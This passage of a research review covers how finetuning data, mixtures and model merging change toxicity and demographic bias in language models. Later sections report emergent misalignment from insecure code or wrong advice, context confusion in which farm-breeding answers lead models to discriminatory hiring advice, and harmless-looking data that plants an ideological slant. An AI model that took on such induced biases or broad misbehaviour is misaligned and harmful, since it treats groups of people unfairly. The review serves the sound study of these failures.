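The problem also disappeared in bigger models. At 13B, the model finetuned on the same mixture produced toxic text for 0.1% of prompts overall and no more than 1.2% for any group. The overall rate rose again to 3.0% at 30B and 7.7% at 65B, but at those sizes the rate for Native Americans was zero and the highest rate was for women, at 17.4% and 26.2%. Models finetuned on ShareGPT alone had overall rates of 0.1% at 30B and 0.6% at 65B.

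### What one run per condition can support

Wang and colleagues give one result for each dataset and model size, with no repeated seeds, so we can't tell how much a group's rate would change if they finetuned the same model again. The number of prompts is not the main source of uncertainty, since with 500 independent responses the standard error of a group's rate is at most 2.2 percentage points.

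ShareGPT and GPT4-Alpaca each scored below 6% at both 7B and 13B, while Code-Alpaca scored 84.3% and 92.0%. These differences are too large and consistent to dismiss. How the human-written mixture compares with its parts is much less certain, because the mixture went from second lowest of the five to second highest when the model size changed.

Patterns across groups are even less certain. After finetuning on Dolly, the 7B model produced toxic text for 1.2% of prompts about Native Americans, its lowest rate for any group, while the 13B model did so for 97.2%. Size may matter, but when a result changes this much between two related models, researchers need several runs before they can attribute it to the data. The 75.6% for the larger mixture shows that a low average can hide a high rate for one group, but not that mixing these datasets generally harms Native Americans.

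The comparison doesn't isolate domain either. The datasets also differ in who or what wrote the responses, and in the length and number of responses. The larger mixture has about 33 times as many examples as Dolly, which also meant many more training steps. Code-Alpaca, which is about programming, is the closest to a single-domain dataset. Finetuning on it barely changed LLaMA's toxicity at 7B and raised it at 13B, perhaps because programming exercises contain little about how to respond to hateful prompts.

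### The pretrained model and the recipe

The same data can have very different effects on different pretrained models. Wang and colleagues finetuned both LLaMA-2 7B and the original LLaMA on the larger mixture. Afterward, 39.9% of LLaMA-2's completions were toxic, compared with 10.6% of the original LLaMA's, although LLaMA-2 had been the less toxic model before finetuning, at 77.3%. LLaMA-2's toxicity rates after finetuning ranged from 3.6% for Muslims to 90.8% for women.

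Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Camels in a Changing Climate*, then revised the mixture. They halved Flan V2 and CoT, dropped Dolly and added several datasets, including more responses generated by GPT-4. On LLaMA-2 7B, toxicity was 39.9% with the old mixture and 7.0% with the new one. ShareGPT alone, the best single dataset from the earlier work, scored 12.6%, between the two mixtures. At 70B the mixtures differed little, with 0.0% for the old and 0.5% for the new.

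All these models date from 2023, and today's chatbots usually go through further stages of training. In direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, a model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Adding this stage lowered the new 7B model's toxicity from 7.0% to 0.5%. But *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested released versions of OLMo 3, an open model, and found that DPO raised the rate of unsafe answers after instruction tuning had lowered it. The versions differed in data and training objective, and the test didn't compare demographic groups.

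### Finetuning a chatbot again

Developers often finetune a model that is already a chatbot. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) used LoRA to finetune six small chat models on Dolly, which does not intentionally contain toxic text, in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*. The table gives the percentage of toxic responses before and after finetuning. The overall figure covers 2,400 prompts, and the figure for each topic covers 100.

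| Model | Overall | Race | Gender | Age | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.3 → 5.8 | 12 → 9 | 15 → 12 | 9 → 5 | 8 → 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 → 7.3 | 3 → 6 | 4 → 10 | 1 → 5 | 9 → 6 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.1 → 8.8 | 1 → 8 | 1 → 6 | 1 → 5 | 3 → 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.6 → 6.0 | 1 → 10 | 0 → 6 | 0 → 4 | 1 → 10 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.5 → 6.6 | 1 → 9 | 5 → 15 | 2 → 4 | 5 → 11 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.9 → 6.4 | 1 → 8 | 5 → 8 | 3 → 6 | 5 → 7 |

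Overall toxicity rose in five of the six models, but the change varied by topic. In Phi-3-mini, for example, toxic responses increased by ten percentage points for gender and by two for age. A single response changes a topic's rate by a full percentage point. The table reports rates by topic rather than by demographic group, so it can't show whether the models became more hostile to women than to men.

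Finetuning on Dolly had the opposite effect on the original LLaMA, lowering the 7B model's toxicity from 85.4% to 72.1%. The two experiments used different prompts and classifiers, but the difference in starting models is a plausible explanation. A raw pretrained model doesn't tend to decline hateful requests, so almost any instruction data can make it less toxic. Finetuning a chat model, which does tend to decline them, on data without refusals may weaken that tendency. The same reasoning would apply to finetuning an existing chatbot on a new domain.

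### Level and direction in newer models

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions, but not single datasets with mixtures. Its results help distinguish a reduction in bias from a shift. The tuned models showed less bias on BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, though some bias remained in all nine categories. In the paper's other experiments, modelled on surveys that vary a fictional person's attributes, biases could reverse direction.

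*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) gave models a demographic identity and an occupation, then scored the expertise of the text they produced. Instruction tuning generally raised the scores but left the ranking of the demographic groups mostly unchanged.

Instruction tuning can also introduce a gap between demographic groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) asked models to judge text, such as how offensive it is, from a particular group's point of view. In 11 pretrained models, naming the group improved results for nearly every group. In the instruction-tuned versions, it still improved results for White people and men but worsened them for Black people, Asian people and women.

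Alignment may affect bias unevenly because its training data covers some groups better than others. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* discusses a recent argument that bias is stronger for attributes such as disability, which get less attention than race or gender. But the paper found that bias against combinations of attributes was equally low before and after tuning. This suggests either that developers had already made the pretrained models safer or that the number of relevant examples matters less than this argument implies.

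### Choosing a mixture without measuring bias

Methods that search for a better mixture usually judge it by skill. Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DYNAMIXSFT*, adjust how often training draws on each dataset as it proceeds. At intervals, the method takes a trial training step on each dataset and records how far the model's loss falls. A running average of these results, *Q*, then changes the dataset's chance of selection:

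$$p_k = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q_k}\,p_k^{(0)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}\,p_j^{(0)}} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

Here *p*ₖ⁽⁰⁾ is the dataset's original share of the mixture and β sets how strongly the results count. The last term guarantees each of the *K* datasets a minimum chance of selection. On the revised mixture from Ivison and colleagues, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on ten benchmarks from 50.0 to 52.6.

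None of the ten benchmarks measures group bias or toxicity, although the mixture's developers had tested it with ToxiGen. The formula doesn't account for groups either, so a dataset that makes the model treat groups less equally still gains weight if the model learns quickly from it.

Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, used a design that could measure such effects. They generated eight kinds of task from one collection of neuroscience papers and finetuned models on many combinations, always with 6,000 examples. They then estimated how much each kind of task helped or harmed performance on a task absent from the training data:

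$$y_T(M) = \mu_T + \sum_S \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S + \text{error}$$

In this equation, *y* is accuracy on task *T* after training on mixture *M*, *z* is 1 if the mixture contains source *S* and 0 if it doesn't, and β is the effect of adding *S*. For the largest model, which sources the mixture contained explained 77% of the variation in accuracy, and the number of sources explained 11%.

One unhelpful source could cancel the benefit of the others. Without finetuning, the model answered 20% of the multi-step reasoning questions correctly. Training on all seven other tasks raised this only to 22%, but a selected mixture that left out three of them, including critiques of research methods, raised it to 34%. These results measure only accuracy. Measuring the gap between demographic groups instead would show which datasets widen that gap and whether the number of datasets matters in itself.

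### Mixing data or merging models

Instead of pooling datasets, developers can finetune a separate model on each and merge the results, in the simplest case by averaging their weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i \alpha_i \theta_i, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) compared how this and pooling affect demographic bias. They finetuned BERT to classify tweets from two deliberately skewed datasets. In the first, men wrote 80% of the tweets with a positive label and 20% of those with a negative label, while age was balanced. In the second, young authors wrote those same shares, while gender was balanced.

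The table shows how far the rates of predicted labels differed between groups, so lower is fairer.

| Model | Gap by age | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on the dataset with that bias | 0.185 | 0.122 |
| Finetuned on both datasets pooled | 0.099 | 0.033 |
| Merged from two separate models | 0.063 | 0.047 |

Pooling helped because it narrowed the gap between men's share of the positive tweets and their share of the negative ones. If the datasets are the same size, men wrote 65% of the positive tweets in the pool and 35% of the negative ones, so the gap falls from 60 points to 30. When Zaman and colleagues instead planted artificial words that determined the label, each word predicted the label as reliably after pooling as before. The pooled model still learned most of these shortcuts, while the merged model lost nearly all of them. However, merging preserves whatever the separate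 models have in common, including any shared bias.

The result for age favours merging less than it seems. The researchers chose the averaging weights separately for each kind of bias, so the two figures in the last row come from different merged models, while both pooled figures come from the same model. The pooled model was also more accurate than the merged models, at 89.4% compared with about 87%.

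Merging can also be uneven across groups. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, finetuned LLaMA-2 7B to detect hate speech separately on posts about each group. They added the resulting changes in weights to the original model, scaled by a factor λ:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_g (\theta_g - \theta_0)$$

Compared with finetuning one model on all the posts, this improved fairness for five of seven gender groups but only three of eight racial groups, averaged over three seeds. In another test, adding the change learned from posts about Native Americans to the model trained on all the posts kept accuracy stable but widened the gaps between racial groups. The dataset has only 153 posts about Native Americans, and the experiment split it by group instead of by domain.

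Larger comparisons of mixing and merging tend to report overall safety. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained models on safety examples and general requests in six languages. After ordinary finetuning, the data mixture reduced harmful answers by 56.6% relative to the starting model, while four merging methods reduced them by 45.2% to 58.2%. The paper doesn't break down harm by demographic group.

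*BYOL* (2026) finetuned Gemma-3 for Chichewa and Māori, merged the results with general-purpose models, and then tested for social bias. On English tests including BBQ and ToxiGen, the merged models scored close to Google's original chat model, and the unmerged finetuned models scored worst. Merging seems to have kept some of the original model's behaviour that finetuning on new data would otherwise have weakened.

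## Harmless training data from one domain that produces gender bias in another

A model can start giving unfair advice about men and women after finetuning on text about livestock. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, finetuned four chat models on acceptable answers about selecting animals by sex, then asked them about fairness between men and women. The models often applied the farm rules to people. The researchers call this *context confusion*, where a model learns a behaviour that is right in one context and repeats it in another where it is wrong.

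### Farm animals and job candidates

The four models were Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3-8B from Meta, and Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B from Alibaba. All are open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and all had already been instruction-tuned. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,000 training questions with answers and 1,000 matching test questions. One training question is about how a breeding coordinator should decide which candidates to match, defer or remove when the records mention sex, kinship and seasonal readiness. The matching test question is about how a mentorship coordinator can keep records of gender, kinship and seasonal availability from leading to discrimination.

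Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for misalignment, meaning conflict with human values. Answers counted as coherent if their coherence score was above 50, and as misaligned if their misalignment score was 70 or more. The researchers had also used GPT-5.6 Luna to screen the training answers, and removed those it rated as misaligned, generally fewer than 1%.

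Bakman and colleagues built two more pairs of domains in the same way. For the first pair, they trained models to recommend keeping and sharing research data, then tested them on the privacy of app users. For the second, they trained models on descriptions of dangerous acts, such as boxing, then tested them on people's physical safety. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers to the questions about men and women, averaged over three random seeds.

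| Model | Before finetuning | After farm answers | After research data answers | After dangerous acts answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 | 29.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 | 43.6 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 | 51.1 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

The farm answers raised the rate at least tenfold in every model. The other two training sets were just as large and hardly changed it, so finetuning as such was not the cause. Short answers are also unlikely to be the cause, because the other two training sets taught them too. Short answers leave more out, and in the paper's examples the finetuned models replied in a few sentences where the original models had listed safeguards at length.

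General safety tests would not have revealed the problem. After training on the farm answers, no model's rate of misaligned answers rose by more than 1.6 percentage points on any of three such tests. One of the three is a set of eight open-ended questions that researchers often use to detect broad misbehaviour. Misaligned answers did become slightly more common on privacy, where Llama-3.2-3B's rate rose from 2.4% to 8.9%.

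### What the rate counts

The judge rated misalignment in general, so the figures don't show whether the models favoured men or women. In the mentorship example, the finetuned Qwen3-8B replied that sex should change eligibility only when it affects things like "compatibility, reproductive status, availability, or safe pairing". The judge gave this reply 75. It is a strange and inadequate answer to a question about preventing discrimination, but it doesn't put either sex at a disadvantage. By the definitions used for the sentiment models, the experiment measures how often answers go wrong, not the spread between groups or its direction.

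The rates also come from questions that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to resemble the training questions. A model that fails half of them wouldn't necessarily fail half of all questions about gender, and the tests included no standard measure of gender bias such as BBQ or WinoBias. To see how much the similar wording mattered, the researchers had a model rephrase the test questions as differently as possible. The rates for the two Qwen models fell substantially but stayed well above the original level. The effect on the Llama models was smaller and less consistent.

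The choice of cutoff matters less, because moving it anywhere between 50 and 90 changed the rates but not the pattern. The training answers, test questions and scores all came from the same family of models, which is a harder problem because a weakness in that family could affect all three. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters are also small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may distinguish the contexts more reliably.

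### Adding general or targeted examples

Developers often mix safety examples into finetuning data to preserve a model's good behaviour. Bakman and colleagues tried this with 500 to 4,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled safe across 19 kinds of harm in an existing dataset. In a separate run, they used another safety dataset of 2,483 examples.

In the main results, which concern privacy, the added examples did not reliably reduce misaligned answers, even when they outnumbered the training data four to one, and adding more did not steadily help. In an appendix that reports the same test for gender, general safety data also failed to eliminate the problem, although it brought modest improvements for the Qwen models. The paper gives these results only as charts.

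Examples from the affected domain worked far better. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write good answers to some of the test questions, added 10 to 250 of these answers to the 1,000 training examples, and tested the models on the remaining questions. Misalignment fell to its original level with 50 added examples for privacy and 25 for gender. For physical safety, it took 10 for the Llama models and 50 for the Qwen models.

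In the gender experiment, a mixture with 2.4% targeted examples fixed the bias, which remained when 80% of the mixture was general safety data. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted examples, because they came from the same set of questions as the test. The experiment doesn't show whether 25 answers about mentoring and hiring would also prevent unfair advice on other subjects, such as sport or medical care.

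Showing a finetuned model 2 to 32 good answers from the affected domain along with each question also nearly eliminated the misalignment, except in Llama-3-8B on the gender questions. Instructing the model to distinguish carefully between contexts improved results on privacy by up to six percentage points but sometimes worsened them on the other two tasks. Both kinds of targeted example require the developer to know which domain is at risk, and a developer building a farming assistant has little reason to consider questions about mentoring schemes.

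### Selection questions in Dolly

Synthetic data can only show that context confusion is possible. To test whether it happens with data people really use, Bakman and colleagues searched the Dolly instruction dataset and found 391 questions that ask the model to compare options and choose between them. One asks which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tyre. The matching test question asks which applicants to avoid if you don't want an unreliable employee, and the options include older, disabled and immigrant applicants.

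The researchers finetuned each model on these 391 examples. Because finetuning on Dolly can itself make chat models more toxic, they also finetuned each model on 391 random Dolly examples for comparison. On the questions about group fairness, the selected examples increased misaligned answers more than the random ones did. The paper reports the rates only in charts.

The comparison favored the selected examples because the test questions imitated them. The researchers therefore wrote matching test questions for random sets of 391 examples, repeating this ten times for each model. Misalignment rose much less than with the selected set, so resemblance between training and test questions is not enough to produce the larger increase. The training examples also have to teach something that would be wrong in the new context.

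Some of the resulting answers were openly discriminatory. One training example sorts foods into those to prioritise and those to avoid on a keto diet. The matching question asks whether to prioritise younger or older applicants in a fair hiring decision that avoids age stereotypes. The original Qwen3-8B advised ignoring age. After finetuning, it recommended the younger applicants and justified this with stereotypes. The judge rated this answer 98.

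The Dolly experiment is close to a fair test of data composition, because both training sets come from the same dataset and are the same size. But the selected examples make up only about 2.6% of Dolly, so finetuning on all of Dolly could have a much weaker effect than finetuning on a concentrated set of them.

### How the behaviour transfers

None of this involves a link between a group and a label, as in the example of pooled reviews and comments. The farm answers contain no information about women for a model to learn. Bakman and colleagues propose that the behaviour transfers because the model's internal representations of the two kinds of question, which are lists of numbers, are much alike. The explanation runs as follows:

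1. Before finetuning, a farm question and a workplace question with a similar structure have similar representations.
2. Finetuning adjusts the model's weights so that farm questions lead to answers about selecting by sex. The same adjustment acts on every question, so it moves the two representations in nearly the same direction.
3. The workplace question's new representation sets off the behaviour that the model learned for farms.

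A single linear layer illustrates the second step. It multiplies a representation *h* by a table of weights *W*, and finetuning changes the weights by Δ*W*, so the output changes by

$$h(W + \Delta W) - hW = h\,\Delta W$$

Suppose the model represents the farm question as (1, 0.1), the workplace question as (0.9, 0.2) and an unrelated question as (0, 1), and finetuning adds twice the first number to its tendency to select by sex. That tendency then rises by 2.0 on the farm question, 1.8 on the workplace question and 0 on the unrelated question. Real models have many nonlinear layers, so this example offers only an intuition.

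Measurements of the models fit the explanation. Farm and workplace questions had similar representations before finetuning, and finetuning shifted them in similar ways. Questions from Dolly and from XSTest, a safety test, were generally less similar to the farm questions in both respects. Adding the average shift of the training questions to the test questions' representations in the original models produced clearly more misaligned answers than adding a random shift did.

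*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern in models finetuned on harmful data. The more the representations of training and test prompts overlapped, the more similarly finetuning shifted them.

These results don't yet show that the initial similarity *causes* the transfer. To test that, Bakman and colleagues made the two kinds of question less similar during finetuning. At every layer, they subtracted a multiple of the average test-question representation, μ, from the representation of each word in the training questions:

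$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda\mu$$

Misalignment fell substantially in most cases. The models still learned most of the training data. Their average loss on the training answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in ordinary finetuning.

Part of the improvement may come from this weaker learning. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, finetuned five models on unsafe or flattering advice in one domain and measured how often they gave such advice in others. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the strength of regularisation reduced bad advice in other domains mainly because the model had learned it less well in the first. Comparing models trained with and without the intervention, at the same loss on the farm answers, would show whether weaker learning explains part of the improvement here.

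### Which domain is added

Adding a few workplace answers to the farm answers reliably removed the gender bias, but adding general safety data did not do so reliably. Both datasets are mixtures, so the number of domains wouldn't have predicted the difference. This agrees with Siboni and Rostami's finding that the choice of sources explained far more of a mixture's accuracy than the number of sources did.

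The proposed mechanism may explain this. If the model represents general safety questions quite differently from farm questions, it can learn to answer them well without changing how it treats workplace questions. A workplace example forces it to distinguish workplace questions from farm questions, which it had represented almost alike. Bakman and colleagues didn't measure how the model represented the safety data they added, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

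The study also didn't pool its three training sets, which would have been the most direct test of whether variety changes bias. If this explanation is right, adding the answers about research data and boxing to the farm answers would triple the number of domains but leave most of the gender bias, because neither addition contains a question about treating men and women fairly.

The effect of going from one domain to two also depends on which domain the developer starts with. Adding workplace advice to farm answers should reduce bias, but adding farm answers to recipes could introduce it.

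### Narrow data that is harmful

Context confusion resembles *emergent misalignment*, in which finetuning on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave on many unrelated topics. In the original experiment, summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned models on code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic answers to general questions. Neither secure code nor flawed code presented as teaching material had this effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extended the finding to incorrect advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice in each domain caused broad misalignment to a similar degree, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones.

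In Bakman and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the training answers were acceptable and the damage stayed mostly in one domain. The researchers also compared each finetuned model's representations of misaligned and aligned answers to find the direction that separates them. The directions for gender, privacy and physical safety were nearly unrelated, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment had found that different harmful datasets produce much the same direction.

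Emergent misalignment also affects how models treat demographic groups. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, finetuned eight open models on 13 datasets, such as incorrect financial advice, and tested them on 400 ambiguous BBQ questions, where the only correct answer is that the text doesn't say. The researchers expressed the change in the rate *r* of biased answers as a share of the room it had to rise:

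$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

The average Δ was 0.236, meaning the rate rose nearly a quarter of the way to 100%. The average was −0.007 for controls finetuned on good answers, nearly all to the same questions. The increase in bias therefore came from the bad answers rather than from narrow training on car repair or careers itself. It was fairly even across attributes, ranging from 0.205 for sexual orientation to 0.262 for religion, with gender identity at 0.237.

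It varied much more between models.

| Model | Biased answers before (%) | After, average of 13 datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 10.2 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.3 | 41.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 11.6 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.1 | 6.1 |

Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama changed more than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The two newest models changed least, but the researchers suspect that for one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, LoRA adapted too little of its unusual architecture to have much effect.

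These rates also don't distinguish guesses that follow a stereotype from guesses that go against it, because the AI judges had instructions to count any unjustified choice of a group as stereotyping. Some of the increase could come from models guessing more often. The judges also agreed only moderately with a human annotator about discrimination, scoring 0.61 and 0.57 on roughly 22 answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each combination of model and dataset was run only once.

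As with the farm answers, a general test could miss the change. Models finetuned on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight open-ended questions common in such studies, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. The insecure code dataset has the weakest control because its secure code was written for different requests. One model, Ministral, misbehaved considerably more even after training on secure code.

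How far harmful behaviour spreads depends on the pair of domains. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the rate of bad advice in a new domain, *p*ₙₑᵥᵥ, follows from the rate in the training domain:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{training}})$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is a standard transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. The constants α and β differed between pairs of domains, but for a given pair were roughly the same across most models and training settings. The study didn't measure bias between groups. If bias follows the same rule, researchers could use a few runs to estimate how strongly training on one domain affects bias in another.

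### Harmless data with a slant

Harmless data can also carry a point of view. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 dry, defensible answers to economics questions. One version of the answers leaned right and another leaned left, and both passed OpenAI's moderation. Each model's views then shifted in the direction of its training data on unrelated topics, including criminal justice and the environment.

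Some of the shifts concerned demographic groups. When asked for its opinion of Black people, the right-leaning model attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than discrimination. A model finetuned on 150 answers about the superiority of classical music was dismissive when asked about transgender people. These are single examples, so they show that such answers can occur but not how often.

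Graham and colleagues also retrained both economics models with an equal amount of general assistant data mixed in, to test whether this would help. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly from the original GPT-4.1 in all ten topic categories, while the right-leaning model differed in only two. General data helped more here than it had against context confusion, though very unevenly. The test measured political leaning, so it doesn't show whether the mixture also changed what the models wrote about Black or transgender people.
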